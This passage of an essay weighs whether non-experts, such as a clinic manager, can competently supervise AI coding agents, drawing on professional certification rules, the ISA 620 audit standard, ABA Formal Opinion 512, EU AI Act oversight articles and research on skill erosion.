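Inspectors and engineers have to know the field. To become a certified inspector with the American Welding Society, a person normally needs several years of welding-related work and must pass written and practical exams. The exams cover judging welds but don't test whether the person can make one. Building inspectors in England have had to register since 2024, after an assessment of their competence, and may work only on the types of building their registration covers. US states generally let a professional engineer seal plans only if the engineer is competent in that field and was in "responsible charge" of the work, which means personally controlling and supervising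 it.

None of these people could be a non-expert supervisor. If booking systems were regulated like bridges, the clinic manager could own one but could not approve its design.

Auditors have more freedom, since a company's accounts may depend on questions that few accountants can answer. An auditor might need an actuary, for example, to check what a company will owe in pensions. The international standard ISA 620 allows this, but the auditor remains fully responsible for the audit opinion. The auditor has to assess the expert's competence and objectivity, and understand the field well enough to set the task and decide whether the work is adequate. Judging the work includes considering whether the expert's assumptions and methods are reasonable.

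The clinic manager could follow part of ISA 620 when she hires a security tester. She could check who else has employed the tester, whether the supplier is paying them, and whether they tested the version that will go live. But she could not judge whether the tester's methods were reasonable, as the standard also requires. It therefore requires more of an auditor than process controls alone can provide, although much less than the actuary knows.

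The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, takes a similar position on American lawyers who use generative AI. Lawyers need not become experts in the technology, but they must reasonably understand what the particular tool can and cannot do, or get help from someone who does. They must also check its output as closely as the tool and the task require. The opinion assumes that they know the law, so a lawyer who reads an AI-written brief can look up the cases and see whether they support the argument. The clinic manager could learn the agent's general limits from its supplier, but she doesn't know enough about code to check it herself.

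The EU's AI Act sets oversight requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring or credit decisions. Under Article 14, developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses the system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

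Neither article requires an exam or a minimum amount of experience. An organisation could perhaps argue that someone who understands the system's limits and has the power to stop it is competent enough, even if they could not do the work themselves. A regulator might disagree, particularly if the person cannot tell when the output is wrong.

These duties are not yet in force. An amending law moved the start date for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts. An ordinary booking system would probably not count as high-risk anyway, so the clinic manager may have to decide for herself how much competence is needed.

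### Losing the people who could check

The clinic manager's controls depend on engineers, testers and people who write standards. Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2026 that using agents erodes the skill people need to oversee them. If that is right, a company could adopt agents under good supervision and find some years later that the same staff can no longer supervise them.

Students in Balepur and colleagues' study understood their code less well when they built it with an agent, which suggests how a loss of expertise might begin. But the study covered only one small project, so it cannot show whether experienced programmers forget what they already know, or whether beginners who use agents ever catch up.

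The manager has no programming skill to lose, but she may depend on an engineer who does. If the engineer also lets an agent write and review everything, the engineer's approval will gradually become less reliable. The manager probably won't notice, because the reports will look the same. After three years with an automatic system, her receptionists might also forget how to run a day's appointments on paper, which was the clinic's plan for a server failure.

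Skills can also become scarce when demand for them grows quickly, even if nobody loses them. In the early 1970s, US utilities ordered so many nuclear plants that there were too few experienced people to build them. Altman and colleagues report that a new owner generally had to choose between an experienced firm's fourth or fifth team and an inexperienced firm's first. They warned that serious problems might return if orders grew very quickly again, or if construction stopped for so long that the industry lost its experience. If thousands of small businesses start building their own software with agents, competent security testers may also become hard to find.

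Using agents need not reduce what people know. Supervising agents apparently taught the operator of the healthcare platform a good deal about how tests and monitors fail. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, Holden Karnofsky argued that researchers should do alignment work themselves now, partly so that they will be better able to automate it later. A clinic could follow the same advice with little effort by having its engineer do one of the monthly restores by hand and its receptionists practise working on paper for a morning twice a year.
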